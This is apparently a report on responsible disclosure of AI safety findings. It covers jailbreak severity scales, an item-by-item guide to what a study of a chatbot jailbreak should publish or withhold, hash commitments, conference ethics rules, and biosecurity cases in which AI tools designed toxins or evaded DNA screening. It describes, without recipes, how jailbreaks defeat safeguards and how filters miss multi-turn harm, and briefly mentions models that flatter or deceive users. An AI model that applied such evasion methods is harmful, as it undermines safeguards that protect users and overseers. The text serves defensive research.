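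An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far a successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools and information | Output that matches a cyber expert's work or greatly speeds it up |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on | A technique that carries over from one task to another |
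| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | The model does more of the work and the user needs less skill with language models |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain, which Anthropic also calls uplift, depends on how skilled in cyberattacks someone can be and still benefit from a jailbreak. Ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models is needed to use it. A jailbreak might give even experienced hackers something new but require a language model specialist to operate. Another might be simple to use but help only beginners at hacking.

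The quality of the output affects capability gain. If a jailbreak produces twenty supposed software flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to identify those two, which lowers the capability gain score. Breadth is zero if the technique works on only one vulnerability. Discoverability is zero if finding the technique takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential.

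The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. But if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even if anyone can find it and it works on every kind of request. Without this rule, a famous jailbreak that provides nothing beyond what existing tools do could still receive a high total from the other axes.

Assessors can raise the provisional level if they think the calculation understates the danger, but they cannot lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a single output that is serious enough on its own, such as a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. Assessors can also raise it if no fix is likely soon because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability of the model, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with other known problems.

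The power to raise a jailbreak's level makes up for a weakness of adding scores. A jailbreak used to find one devastating software flaw scores nothing for breadth, and nothing for discoverability if the person who discovered the jailbreak has kept it confidential. Its total may then be modest even if it could do great harm. AI Frontiers points out that more limited jailbreaks in high-risk domains are still dangerous.

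*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes examples from both ends of Anthropic's scale for rating jailbreaks. Anthropic gave CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. It gave CJS-0 to a jailbreak that produced the kind of harmless SQL injection example found in common tutorials (SQL injection is a way of slipping commands into a website's database).

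### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw in a component that many programs use to record events. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own commands on affected servers. In the hypothetical example, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find this flaw.

Two versions of the example are set in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could find Log4Shell. The jailbreak therefore gives an attacker something they could not get elsewhere, so it receives a more severe rating. It would also meet Anthropic's first reason for raising a level, because the output is a new critical flaw in widely used software.

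In the third version, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak's capability gain is zero, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0. The model's behaviour is the same in all three versions, but the rating fell because the tools available to everyone had improved.

Ratings and decisions to withhold something therefore need dates. Later in 2026 Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on building exploits for the Chrome browser. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Anthropic's own Mythos model. A jailbreak that unlocked this ability in a hosted model would have helped attackers much more before GLM-5.3 was available than afterwards.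 GLM-5.3 did not help all attackers equally, because running it without its safeguards takes a great deal of computing power. The figures come from Anthropic's own tests, and Anthropic competes with Zhipu.

Attackers exploited Log4Shell heavily while scanners and patches were still spreading, so the example does not show that publishing a flaw is safe just because everyone will soon know about it. The right baseline for a publication decision is what attackers would have if the team did not publish.

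### Objections to the scale

Anthropic has an interest in how people rate jailbreaks of its own models. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes the company as trying to write rules for the whole industry, and reports that less capable models could find the same security holes that the alleged Fable 5 jailbreak had exposed. Such a jailbreak gets a low rating on a scale that begins with capability gain, which suits the vendor. The low rating may still be right, and Techzine agrees with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor at most. The floor rule offers some protection because a self-serving assessor cannot argue a high total down, but the assessor also chooses the scores that make up the total.

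By November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had released version 1.0 of a similar system, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. It too covers only jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls Anthropic's draft "strikingly similar" to it. The Forum also uses four factors and a moving baseline, but it scores each factor from 0 to 3 and defines the ends of its scales in concrete terms:

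- For capability gain, 3 means that the jailbroken model can attack about as well as a model with no safeguards.
- For capability scope, 3 means that the jailbreak works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without being redesigned.
- For ease of deployment, 0 means that a person with a high degree of knowledge has to steer the model, and 3 means that a novice can start an automated attack with little effort.
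- For ease of discovery, 0 means that finding the jailbreak takes a lot of money, special access or special infrastructure, and 3 means that anyone can look it up.

The Forum stresses that a jailbreak scored zero may still be harmful, and that ordinary policies and security ratings should deal with it. It is accepting comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework until then. Involving more companies reduces the influence of any one of them, but Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, so the authors are still vendors rating flaws in their own products.

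Both systems cover only cyberattacks, where an assessor can often run a scanner and see whether it finds the same flaw. Nobody can run a comparable check on a jailbreak that makes a model more manipulative. The scale fits behavioural flaws even less well, because when a model flatters or deceives its users without anyone prompting it to, there may be no attacker whose capability an assessor could measure.

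The harm an attacker can do with a jailbreak also depends on where the model is running. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft considers an incident's severity to depend on its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, rather than on the technique alone. The same prompt may produce an offensive paragraph in a simple chatbot but leak customer records from an AI agent connected to a company's systems.

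Some scoring systems do not consider what attackers already have. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for AI models, gives a score out of 10:

**Score = 10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.3 × R + 0.3 × F)**

V is the share of vendors affected, M is the share of models, R is the share of harmful subjects the technique can be adapted to, and F (fidelity) is how closely the answers match what the attacker asked for. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and has an average fidelity of 80% scores 6.95. A jailbreak that worked everywhere and reproduced a school textbook perfectly would score 10 on 0DIN's scale but CJS-0 on Anthropic's. 0DIN's score shows how widely safeguards have failed, but it is a poor guide to whether publishing the prompt would help an attacker.

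### Using the scale for a publication decision

Anthropic's scale rates the danger of a jailbreak, but a research team has to decide whether to withhold a particular paragraph, table or file. A paper on a CJS-4 jailbreak can contain a success rate that doesn't help anyone carry out an attack. The team can use the rating to decide how carefully to check the paper, but the rating alone doesn't determine what to remove.

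The capability gain criterion also works well for jailbreaks. If the answers a jailbreak unlocks add nothing to what is already available, publishing the prompt adds little danger for now. The team should still consider the next model, because a prompt that gets only textbook answers today may get much better ones from the successor if the vendor has not fixed the underlying weakness.

Under the CJS scale's discoverability criterion, a jailbreak is more severe if its technique is already public, but that makes publishing it less concerning. Publishing is most dangerous for a confidential technique with a discoverability score of zero, because publication raises that score.

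The team can therefore score the jailbreak as it stands and as it would be after each possible publication. In an invented example with axes from 0 to 4, a confidential jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain, 3 for breadth, 2 for ease of weaponization and 0 for discoverability, a total of 9. A general explanation of the weakness might raise discoverability to 1 and the total to 10. Publishing the prompts would raise discoverability to 4 and the total to 13. Releasing attack code as well would raise ease of weaponization to 4 and the total to 15. Capability gain and breadth stay the same because they depend on the model and on existing tools. The increases roughly rank the items but do not measure harm, because the levels are meant to rise much faster than the totals.

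The floor rule transfers less well. A vendor that overrates a jailbreak mainly wastes some staff time on an urgent response. But if reviewers of a paper could only move items towards secrecy, they would end up withholding findings that defenders need. The CJS scale has no axis for the benefit to defenders, so the team has to assess that separately and should be free to revise its first judgement in either direction.

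### Sorting one study item by item

The fictional team with the four chatbots can apply the tests to its own study. Suppose three of the companies run their models on their own servers and have blocked the jailbreak. The fourth chatbot runs on an open-weight model, so downloaded copies remain vulnerable. The jailbreak unlocks help that attackers could not easily get elsewhere.

| Item | What an attacker would still need | Decision |
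|---|---|---|
| Aggregate results, such as success rates for each model | The whole technique | Publish |
| Taxonomy of the weaknesses that the team found | A working prompt for at least one category | Publish the categories without recipes |
| Mechanism, meaning why the safeguards fail | A way to trigger the failure reliably | Publish in general terms |
| Redacted example | The missing words, which may be easy to guess | Publish only if other people cannot restore it |
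| Full prompts | Access to a vulnerable copy | Withhold, and send to the vendors |
| Harmful outputs | Whatever the instructions call for, such as equipment | Withhold, even after a fix |
| Attack code | Access to a vulnerable copy and perhaps some setup | Withhold, and consider access for vetted testers |
| Defence code | The attacks that it blocks | Publish after checking what it reveals |

These decisions are starting points. If all four models ran only on their makers' servers and the fixes had held up against variants, the team could reconsider its decision about the prompts.

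The taxonomy is harder to judge than its row suggests. Vendors can check their products against a list of ten broad weaknesses. But if the team adds ten subtypes to each weakness, a success rate for each subtype, and notes on which ones combine well, an attacker learns where to start and what to skip. The individual techniques may already be on public forums, so the ranking could be the part of the paper most useful to an attacker. The team can publish the broad categories with one overall success rate for each and send the detailed breakdown to the vendors.

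Explaining why an attack works can also help both developers and attackers. Suppose a paper reports that a filter checks each message separately and so misses harm spread over several messages. Developers can use this to decide what to redesign. It also gives attackers a direction, but they still have to work out a conversation that succeeds. Publishing the exact threshold at which the filter reacts would spare them much of that work. Most developers can redesign their own filters without knowing this one's threshold, so it belongs in the private report to the vendor.

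Harmful outputs are more dangerous when a team publishes them with an expert's marks. A hundred answers of mixed quality are of limited use to someone who cannot tell which are correct, and the marks show which ones are. Average marks are safe to publish, as long as readers cannot link them to particular answers.

Attack code is what other researchers most often need, because they may not be able to reproduce a result without it. The industry consortium MLCommons (2026) lists fully auditable and reproducible attack code as a priority in its plans for a jailbreak benchmark, so that others can validate and regenerate the test cases. The same features make the code convenient for an attacker. A research team can sometimes publish the code that grades answers and calculates success rates while withholding the code that writes the prompts. Other researchers could then check the arithmetic and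 run the grader on their own data, but they could not confirm that the attack works.

A defence can reveal the attack it blocks. Anthropic notes that people can sometimes build an exploit from a security patch alone. The team's filter creates the same risk if its files include the blocked phrases or the prompts used to train it. Even without these examples, an attacker with a copy of the filter can test new prompts against it in private until one gets through. The team could publish the filter's design and test results without the examples, or give the filter to the vendors first and release it once they have installed it. Withholding the filter permanently would hurt the people who run the open-weight model, because a filter placed in front of it may be the only protection they can add without retraining it.

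Items that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. The paper might describe the mechanism, the appendix might include a redacted example, and a test file in the code repository might contain the redacted words. Before publication, someone who did not work on the study should read all the material together and try to rebuild the attack from it. The set should include earlier drafts and the repository's version history, which may still contain prompts the team deleted.

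## What are the options between open publication and secrecy, and who decides?

After sorting a study item by item, a research team has several options between publishing an item and keeping it secret. It can publish part of the item, delay publication, show it to a few people, publish a harmless substitute, or publish a digital fingerprint that lets readers check the item if it ever becomes public.

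### Partial forms of release

Redaction means publishing an item with the dangerous parts removed. It stops readers from copying a prompt directly from a paper, but it works only as long as the missing parts are hard to reconstruct.

Delay protects users while a vendor prepares a fix, but it does little for saved harmful answers, which stay dangerous after the fix.

With vetted access, the team shows the material to selected researchers under agreed terms, who can then check the results without the prompts becoming public. Limited access to the H5N1 papers failed because of the problems of choosing recipients and preventing leaks. Managed access to biological data has the same problems.

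A proxy dataset is a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. The team could withhold its test questions about pathogens and publish questions of similar difficulty about harmless microbes, so that other researchers can run the same grading code. This protects the dangerous questions and answers but not the technique, since a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards on one subject may well work on another. A model may also treat harmless questions differently, so success rates measured on the proxy may not carry over to the withheld questions.

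A hash commitment is a published digital fingerprint of a secret document. It reveals almost nothing about the document, so other researchers can't build on it. If the team later releases the document, researchers can check that nobody has changed it since the team published the fingerprint.

A team can combine these forms. The fictional team with the four chatbots might redact its example, delay publishing its filter until the vendors have installed it, give the attack code to vetted testers and publish a hash of the full prompts.

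### The four-level disclosure ladder

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) arranges most of these options into a ladder. The ladder is one academic's proposal, and no researcher is obliged to follow it.

| Level | What the researcher releases | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data, the evaluation pipeline, overall results and a summary of the uncertainties | The law must allow release of the data |
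| L1, public with redactions | The same material without sensitive prompts, model weights or attack details | The researcher logs the reason for the redactions |
| L2, controlled access | The sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who try to replicate the result or break the system | The recipients accept responsible-disclosure terms |
| L3, delayed release | The fact that the material exists and the reason for holding it, now; the material itself, later | The risk has fallen or protective measures exist |

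At any level above L0, Navaie would also expect the researcher to list and justify each omission, describe any protective measures and how to apply for access, and set a date or condition for reviewing the decision. The proposal follows the pharmaceutical industry, where companies publish trial protocols and side-effect data but keep their synthesis routes secret.

A team using L3 withholds more at first than one using L2 but commits to publishing everything eventually, so the levels don't form a single scale from open to secret. No level covers material that should stay private permanently. A team could put its harmful answers at L3 and review them every year, but the condition for release might never be met.

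L2 is the only level at which outsiders can test a withheld result before its release, and such tests seem to be rare. In a pilot study, Navaie looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. The sample was small, and only one person coded the papers. If nobody outside the team can examine the evidence even in confidence, the team should make a weaker claim.

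### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a document of any length into a string of fixed length. One public standard, SHA-3-512, produces 512 bits, usually written as 128 characters. The same document always gives the same string, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the document, or to find a second document with the same string.

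Anthropic (2026) uses hashes in a public ledger of flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 the ledger had 7,349 entries, for flaws that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers or planned to report. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes the process, which works as follows:

1. Anthropic puts the details of a finding into one document. These include the affected project, the location of the flaw, a technical description, the steps to reproduce it and ratings of how severe it is.
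2. It formats the document in a fixed way, with the fields in sorted order and no spaces between them, because a stray space would change the hash.
3. It computes the SHA-3-512 hash. Until the maintainer has heard about the flaw, the ledger shows only this hash and a commitment date.
4. After sending the report to the maintainer, Anthropic adds the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery.
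5. When the disclosure window closes, it adds the finding's identifier, the project's name and the type of flaw. The entry now links to a page from which anyone can download the original document.
6. The reader runs the downloaded document through SHA-3-512 and compares the result with the hash in the ledger. If the two match, this is the document that Anthropic committed to.

The document contains a SHA-256 hash of the proof-of-concept file that demonstrates the flaw, but not the file itself. Anthropic could therefore publish the description and keep the file private, and anyone who later received a copy could use the hash to check that it was the original.

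### What a commitment proves

A matching hash proves only that the text existed, word for word, when the hash became public, not that the finding is true or serious. Anthropic sent some findings directly to maintainers without having an outside firm check them first, and it warns that these may include false positives. Severity ratings can also be wrong. Outside firms reviewed 302 flaws that Claude had rated critical and agreed with that rating for 170 of them.

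Anthropic takes the commitment date from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day anyone computed or published the hash, so a careful reader would rely on the earliest copy kept by somebody else. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a public security mailing list, quoted the dashboard's headline figures the day after Anthropic announced the dashboard in May. The archived message is independent evidence of what the dashboard showed that day. A research team can get similar evidence for a hash by posting it to a public archive the team does not control.

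Commitments can also mislead if the author picks which ones to reveal. A forecaster could commit to a hundred contradictory predictions and later reveal only the correct one. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a hash. If it edits a finding, the new version gets a new hash and the old entry stays, marked as withdrawn. Readers can count the withdrawn entries, but they cannot read a finding that Anthropic withdrew before revealing it.

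A hash also doesn't force anyone to release the document. About three weeks after the launch, Garrity complained in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten findings had passed Anthropic's stated deadline and were still hidden. Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws. He also noted that the ledger was missing the one numbered flaw Anthropic had named in its first announcement of the project. That flaw, in the FreeBSD operating system, was on the dashboard by November. Because the ledger was public, an outsider could spot the missing and late entries.

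**A hash hides a text only if nobody can guess the text.** Suppose the fictional team commits to the sentence "Chatbot C is the weakest of the four". A reader can hash the same sentence with A, B, C and D and see which result matches the published hash. Even if the reader doesn't know the exact wording, a computer can try millions of variations in a few seconds. Random padding prevents this. The team adds a long random string to the sentence before hashing it and keeps the string secret until it publishes both. Until then, a reader would have to guess the string as well as the sentence.

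Random padding matters most when a team publishes a redacted prompt alongside a hash of the full one. Without padding, an attacker could guess the missing text and check each guess against the hash. The fields Anthropic lists for its documents include no random padding, but a long technical description is very hard to guess word for word.

### Who makes the decision

The authors usually make the first decision about what to publish, and often the only one. They know the material best, but they also gain attention from a striking example, and they can hide a weak result by claiming that the details are too dangerous to publish.

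Colleagues who did not work on the study can review it while the material stays inside the organization. However, they share an employer with the authors, and the employer may have its own reasons to want a result published or suppressed. Outside experts are more independent, and a team of computer scientists may need a chemist to judge whether a model's answer is correct and hard to find elsewhere. Because the expert has to see dangerous material to assess it, the team should send only the parts that need assessment.

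Funders can act earlier than anyone except the authors, because they can require a hazard review as a condition of the grant. The US agency that funded the H5N1 studies had no early warning from such a review.

Navaie proposes a committee for each decision to restrict information. It would have at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert. A company could use its own safety team in place of the expert if the knowledge is proprietary, but it would still need a named external reviewer if the paper claims to reduce catastrophic risk. Claims used to justify deploying a system would need a standing body that keeps minutes.

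The committee would fill in and sign a form with five parts:

- who could misuse the item, how, and on what scale
- how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do
- whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the risk
- which level of the ladder applies
- when the committee will consider wider release

If a part is missing, the committee should not approve the restriction. A public log would record the type of material withheld, the level, the review date and the members' names. Anyone could challenge the restriction, the committee's membership or a missed review date. A second committee, at least half of whose members must be new, would then decide.

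Naming the committee's members gives critics somebody to argue with and the members a reason to be careful, but it may put off experts who do not want their names attached to weapons research. A larger problem is that the committee, which Navaie designed to stop researchers from using safety as an excuse for secrecy, meets only when somebody wants to withhold something. Authors who wrongly think an item is harmless would never have to consult it. The extra requirements also depend on how much people rely on the paper's claim, so a minor paper with a very dangerous appendix would need only the basic committee.

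### What conferences require

In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and non-profit groups, recommended that research leaders look for harmful consequences earlier in a project and that conferences set up a separate review for papers that carry risks. Several large conferences now have a similar process, but their rules differ and keep changing.

Under its code of ethics, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, expects authors who expose a security flaw to follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner. It also expects authors to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct. A separate ethics review mainly covers papers that the ordinary reviewers have flagged (NeurIPS, 2026), so an information hazard they miss may never reach an ethics reviewer. The ordinary reviewers,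 rather than the ethics reviewers, decide whether to accept a paper, and they are supposed to take the code into account.

USENIX Security, one of the four leading computer security conferences, has repeatedly changed its ethics requirements. It made ethics sections mandatory for 2025. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues report in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* that over 20% of submissions in that year's first round were rejected, mainly because of missing ethics sections. For 2026, the conference required signed statements as well as an ethics appendix. For 2027, it only strongly encourages the appendix, but reviewers may still reject a paper on ethical grounds, according to USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026).

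The 2027 rules are stricter about withheld material. Authors must include an open science appendix with every submission, explaining how to get the code and data or why they cannot provide them. USENIX accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason not to make something public, but still asks authors to share the material with reviewers if at all possible. Only the reviewers assigned to the paper may see it. The fictional team could therefore let reviewers test its prompts without publishing them. This is close to Navaie's L2, with the conference doing the vetting. USENIX accepts a paper only on the condition that its authors release every item they safely can.

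USENIX also lets authors ask for an embargo. A first-round paper would normally go online soon after mid-January 2027, but an embargo holds it until the conference opens on 11 August. The delay is at most just under seven months, and authors cannot extend it to wait for a slow vendor.

Conferences on language technology often use a shared review system called ACL Rolling Review. Its checklist suggests, but does not require, that papers carrying risks cite work on measures such as restricting the release of models and publishing defences along with attacks.

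Hantke and colleagues read 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers. The interviewees complained that the policies were complicated, differed between conferences and changed from year to year. Several warned that too many rules would produce empty compliance, with authors asking a language model to write the ethics section. Hantke and colleagues recommend a steering group to coordinate ethics policy for all the conferences.

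Conference review can also come too late to prevent disclosure. USENIX allows authors to post a preprint during review, and a reviewer who then spots a dangerous paragraph can only keep it out of the official version.

### The unilateralist's curse

Each of these procedures governs one team or one conference, but several teams may have the same finding. If each team decides alone, the finding becomes public as soon as one publishes, and that team is likely to be the one that most overestimates the benefit. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this leads to too much publication even if every team is careful and wants only what is best for everybody.

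Suppose four teams independently discover the same jailbreak. Publishing it would do more harm than good, and its true value to the world is −1. None of the teams knows this. Each makes an estimate, which may be too high or too low, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. The errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so the chance that any one team wrongly sees a benefit is about 16%. If q is that chance and N is the number of teams, the chance that at least one publishes is:

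**1 − (1 − q)^N**

| Teams that hold the finding | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |

No team became less careful as the number of teams grew. The hydrogen bomb may be a real case. Four governments are thought to have known how it worked and kept it secret until the late 1970s, when staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and printed it. The staff believed secrecy was feeding the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether they were wrong. Lewis (2018) asked in *Horsepox synthesis* whether scientists who built a horsepox virus in the laboratory were another example.

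Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. The simplest is for research teams to share their data and reasoning before any of them acts. This fails if the teams don't know of each other, and telling other teams about a dangerous finding is risky. People may also still disagree after a full discussion.

A team that cannot talk to the others can require a higher estimate before it publishes. It should ask what the finding is probably worth if every other team has looked at it and decided not to publish. In the model, if the true values of such findings are spread around zero as widely as the errors in the teams' estimates, each of two teams should publish only if its estimate is above 0.54. With four teams, the threshold rises to 1.

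The remaining remedy is for each team to defer to the group in its actions while keeping its own opinion. The teams could follow an existing law or custom, or hold a vote. If they cannot vote, each could act as it thinks the majority would have chosen. The table applies the model to four teams, with one finding that would do harm and one that would do good.

| Rule | Harmful finding (−1) becomes public | Useful finding (+1) becomes public |
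|---|---|---|
| Each team decides alone | 50% | Over 99% |
| Each team publishes only if its estimate is above 1 | 9% | 94% |
| A team publishes only if at least three of the four are in favour | 1% | 88% |

Both remedies greatly reduce harmful publications but also hold back some useful ones. The curse also applies in reverse when any one person can block an action. If the four teams were members of a review committee and each had a veto, they would block the useful finding half the time. A committee should therefore decide by majority.

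Bostrom and colleagues discuss an objection based on Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought they should stay secret, so an imagined vote among them would have gone against leaking. One reply is that the vote could include outsiders whom the decision affects. Another is that people may remember the cases in which defiance turned out well and forget the others. Including outsiders matters a great deal for AI flaws, because researchers at the companies whose models failed may well agree to say nothing if they are the only voters.

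The model also assumes the teams' errors are independent. Real teams read the same papers and talk to the same people, which makes the curse weaker. And if four research teams have found a jailbreak, some attackers have probably found it too, so publishing it would add less harm. A team that learns others have made the same discovery therefore has reason to be more cautious about its own judgement, but also to lower its estimate of the harm from publishing.

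Norms overcome the unilateralist's curse only if everyone follows the same ones. Bostrom and colleagues note that when countries have different laws, the most permissive country effectively sets the rule for all of them. The same applies to conferences, because researchers can submit a paper to whichever one scrutinizes it least.

### A review procedure

The steps below, listed in order, combine parts of Navaie's proposal, the USENIX rules and the remedies for the curse. A small team could do most of them in a few meetings.

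1. Check for hazards before the experiments begin. Write down the most dangerous thing the study could produce, where the team will store it and who can stop the work. If the answer involves mass casualties, get outside advice before going on.
2. List everything the study has produced, including saved outputs, drafts and the history of the code repository.
3. Judge each item separately. Estimate what it would add for attackers and for defenders, and note the date and what the team assumed attackers already have.
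4. Ask an outside expert about any item that the team lacks the knowledge to judge. This should include some items that the authors want to publish, since their mistakes could go in either direction.
5. Find out who else has the finding. If the team cannot ask them, it should assume that others exist and publish a borderline item only if the case for it is clearly strong.
6. Choose the most open form of release that is safe enough for each item. Settle disagreements by majority vote, and let a dissenting member record the reasons.
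7. Notify the vendors that can fix the flaw, and agree when the paper will appear.
8. Give the complete public version to somebody who did not work on the study, and have that person try to rebuild the attack from it.
9. Hash each withheld file with random padding, and post the hashes where the team cannot alter them. Store the padding with the files, because without it nobody can check them later.
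10. Tell the conference or journal what is missing, and offer the reviewers confidential access. Do this before posting a preprint.
11. Log a reason for each item withheld, with the form of release, a date for reviewing the decision and the names of the people who made it.

The log can be short. One entry for the fictional team might read: "We shared the full prompts with the four vendors and two vetted testers. We withheld them from the public because they still work on downloaded copies of one model. We will review this decision in twelve months, or earlier if the prompts appear elsewhere." The entry would end with the names of the people who made the decision.

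## How are findings about biological and chemical weapons handled?

AI researchers are most cautious about publishing when a finding could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Nobody can patch a virus or a poison the way a vendor patches software. A toxic molecule will be just as toxic in twenty years, so an embargo on its structure has no natural end date.

A biological design on a computer cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it, an advantage over software that Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organization in Geneva, pointed out on a Microsoft podcast. This gives defenders places to step in, such as the companies that make DNA to order, which check orders with software they can patch. One study may therefore contain both a flaw in a safeguard, which is safer to publish after a fix, and dangerous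 designs, which remain dangerous after any fix.

### Toxic molecules from a drug-design model

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, a short 2022 article by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, describes an experiment at a small American drug company. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to speak at a conference on how new technology might affect chemical and biological weapons. The company normally used its AI model to design medicines. To prepare for the talk, its scientists used it to design toxic molecules instead.

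In less than six hours, the model proposed 40,000 molecules that met the team's criteria, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). Some were known nerve agents. Many others were new, and the model predicted they would be more toxic than the known ones.

The team published the number of molecules, how long the work took and a warning to other drug designers. It withheld the molecules' structures and never made any of them. David Relman, a researcher at Stanford University, told Michigan Public that the team considered the molecules far too dangerous to publish or make.

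Withholding the list weakened the article's evidence only slightly. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes that the experiment showed how easily a drug-design model can be redirected, but not that any particular molecule was toxic. Printing the structures would not have shown toxicity either, because nobody had tested them. Another team with a similar model could check the main claim by repeating the experiment.

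An attacker with a similar model could repeat it too. In Bostrom's terms, the team removed the data hazard but left the idea hazard. The attacker would still have to run the model, choose among thousands of untested predictions and make the chosen molecule. The article did not help with the last two steps. The team evidently judged that warning other drug designers was worth the remaining risk.

### The Paraphrase Project

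Scientists often order DNA from companies, which screen each order, usually by comparing it with the sequences of proteins known to be dangerous. In 2023 two Microsoft scientists, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, asked whether AI tools for designing proteins could defeat this screening. Such tools can rewrite a protein's sequence in ways meant to preserve its shape and perhaps its function.

Researchers began with variants of a single toxin and asked two large DNA companies to test them. Up to 100% of the variants went undetected, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*.

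The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at MIT, reports that Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council, brought Horvitz and Wittmann's paper to a workshop and told them, "You probably don't want to distribute this." They kept the finding within a small group at first and expanded the group in stages.

| When | Who learned of the flaw | What they received |
|---|---|---|
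| Late 2023 | Two DNA companies and a few trusted contacts, some of them in government | The first results, on one toxin |
| The following months | A confidential group that included DNA companies, makers of screening software and biosecurity organizations | The material they needed to test the software and write patches |
| About July 2024 | Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members | The flaw, details of the patches and directions to the updated software |
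| December 2024 | The public | A preprint with results and recommendations |
| October 2025 | The public, with further material for approved researchers | An article in *Science*, with the sensitive data and code under controlled access |

Jacob Beal, who works on screening software at RTX BBN Technologies, helped the group decide whom to include. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains that someone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be included. Telling such a person adds little danger, and they may be able to help.

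The group tested the screening tools on variants of 72 proteins, of which 62 were toxins and 10 came from viruses, because a patch tested on a single toxin might have caught only variants of that toxin. It generated between a few hundred and a couple of thousand variants of each protein, about 76,000 in all, then used software to predict the shape of each variant. A variant counted as more likely to work if its predicted shape was close to the original protein's and the software was confident in the prediction. The group ran the variants through the screening tools before and after the patches.

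The abstract of *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, says only that detection improved greatly after the patches. *Made-to-order bioweapons?*, a news story published the same day, reported that one tool had missed more than 75% of the potential toxins before the patches. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, also by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reported that the patched tools caught an average of 97% of the variants judged more likely to work. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first describes one weak tool and the second is an average over all of them.

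The percentages also don't measure how many working toxins could have gone undetected. The group made none of the proteins, and Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* notes that it is unclear whether the variants would have kept their function. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told Michigan Public that laboratory work would be an important reality check, but that treaties against biological weapons might prohibit it.

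Another team got around this by using harmless proteins as stand-ins for the real ones, which would have been dangerous, and possibly illegal, to use in the experiment. According to Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues' (2026) summary of that work in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, current design tools may not be able to change a protein enough to evade the patched software while keeping it functional. If the result carries over to toxins, the original flaw was less dangerous than the first screening results suggested.

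Wittmann and colleagues also gave the patched software a harder test. Two of the four tools did well without further changes, and the other two improved after updates. But the tools still mainly look for similarity to known sequences. Wittmann and colleagues warn that the screening tools will fail if AI design tools learn to make working proteins that resemble nothing in nature, and that no replacement is ready for use. The software will need more patches as the design tools improve.

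That paper also shows how a team can publish a weakness without naming a target. It identifies the software only as the tools of Providers 1 to 4. Readers learn how much the tools differ, but an attacker cannot tell from the paper which supplier to try first, and a DNA company cannot tell which software to buy.

### Managed access through IBBIS

Before publishing in *Science*, the group consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organizations and policy experts, who gave contradictory advice. Some wanted full openness so that other scientists could reproduce the work and build on it. Others said the possible consequences were so severe that nobody should ever share such information. The group submitted a manuscript that left out some sensitive details and explained why, but the peer reviewers asked for those details.

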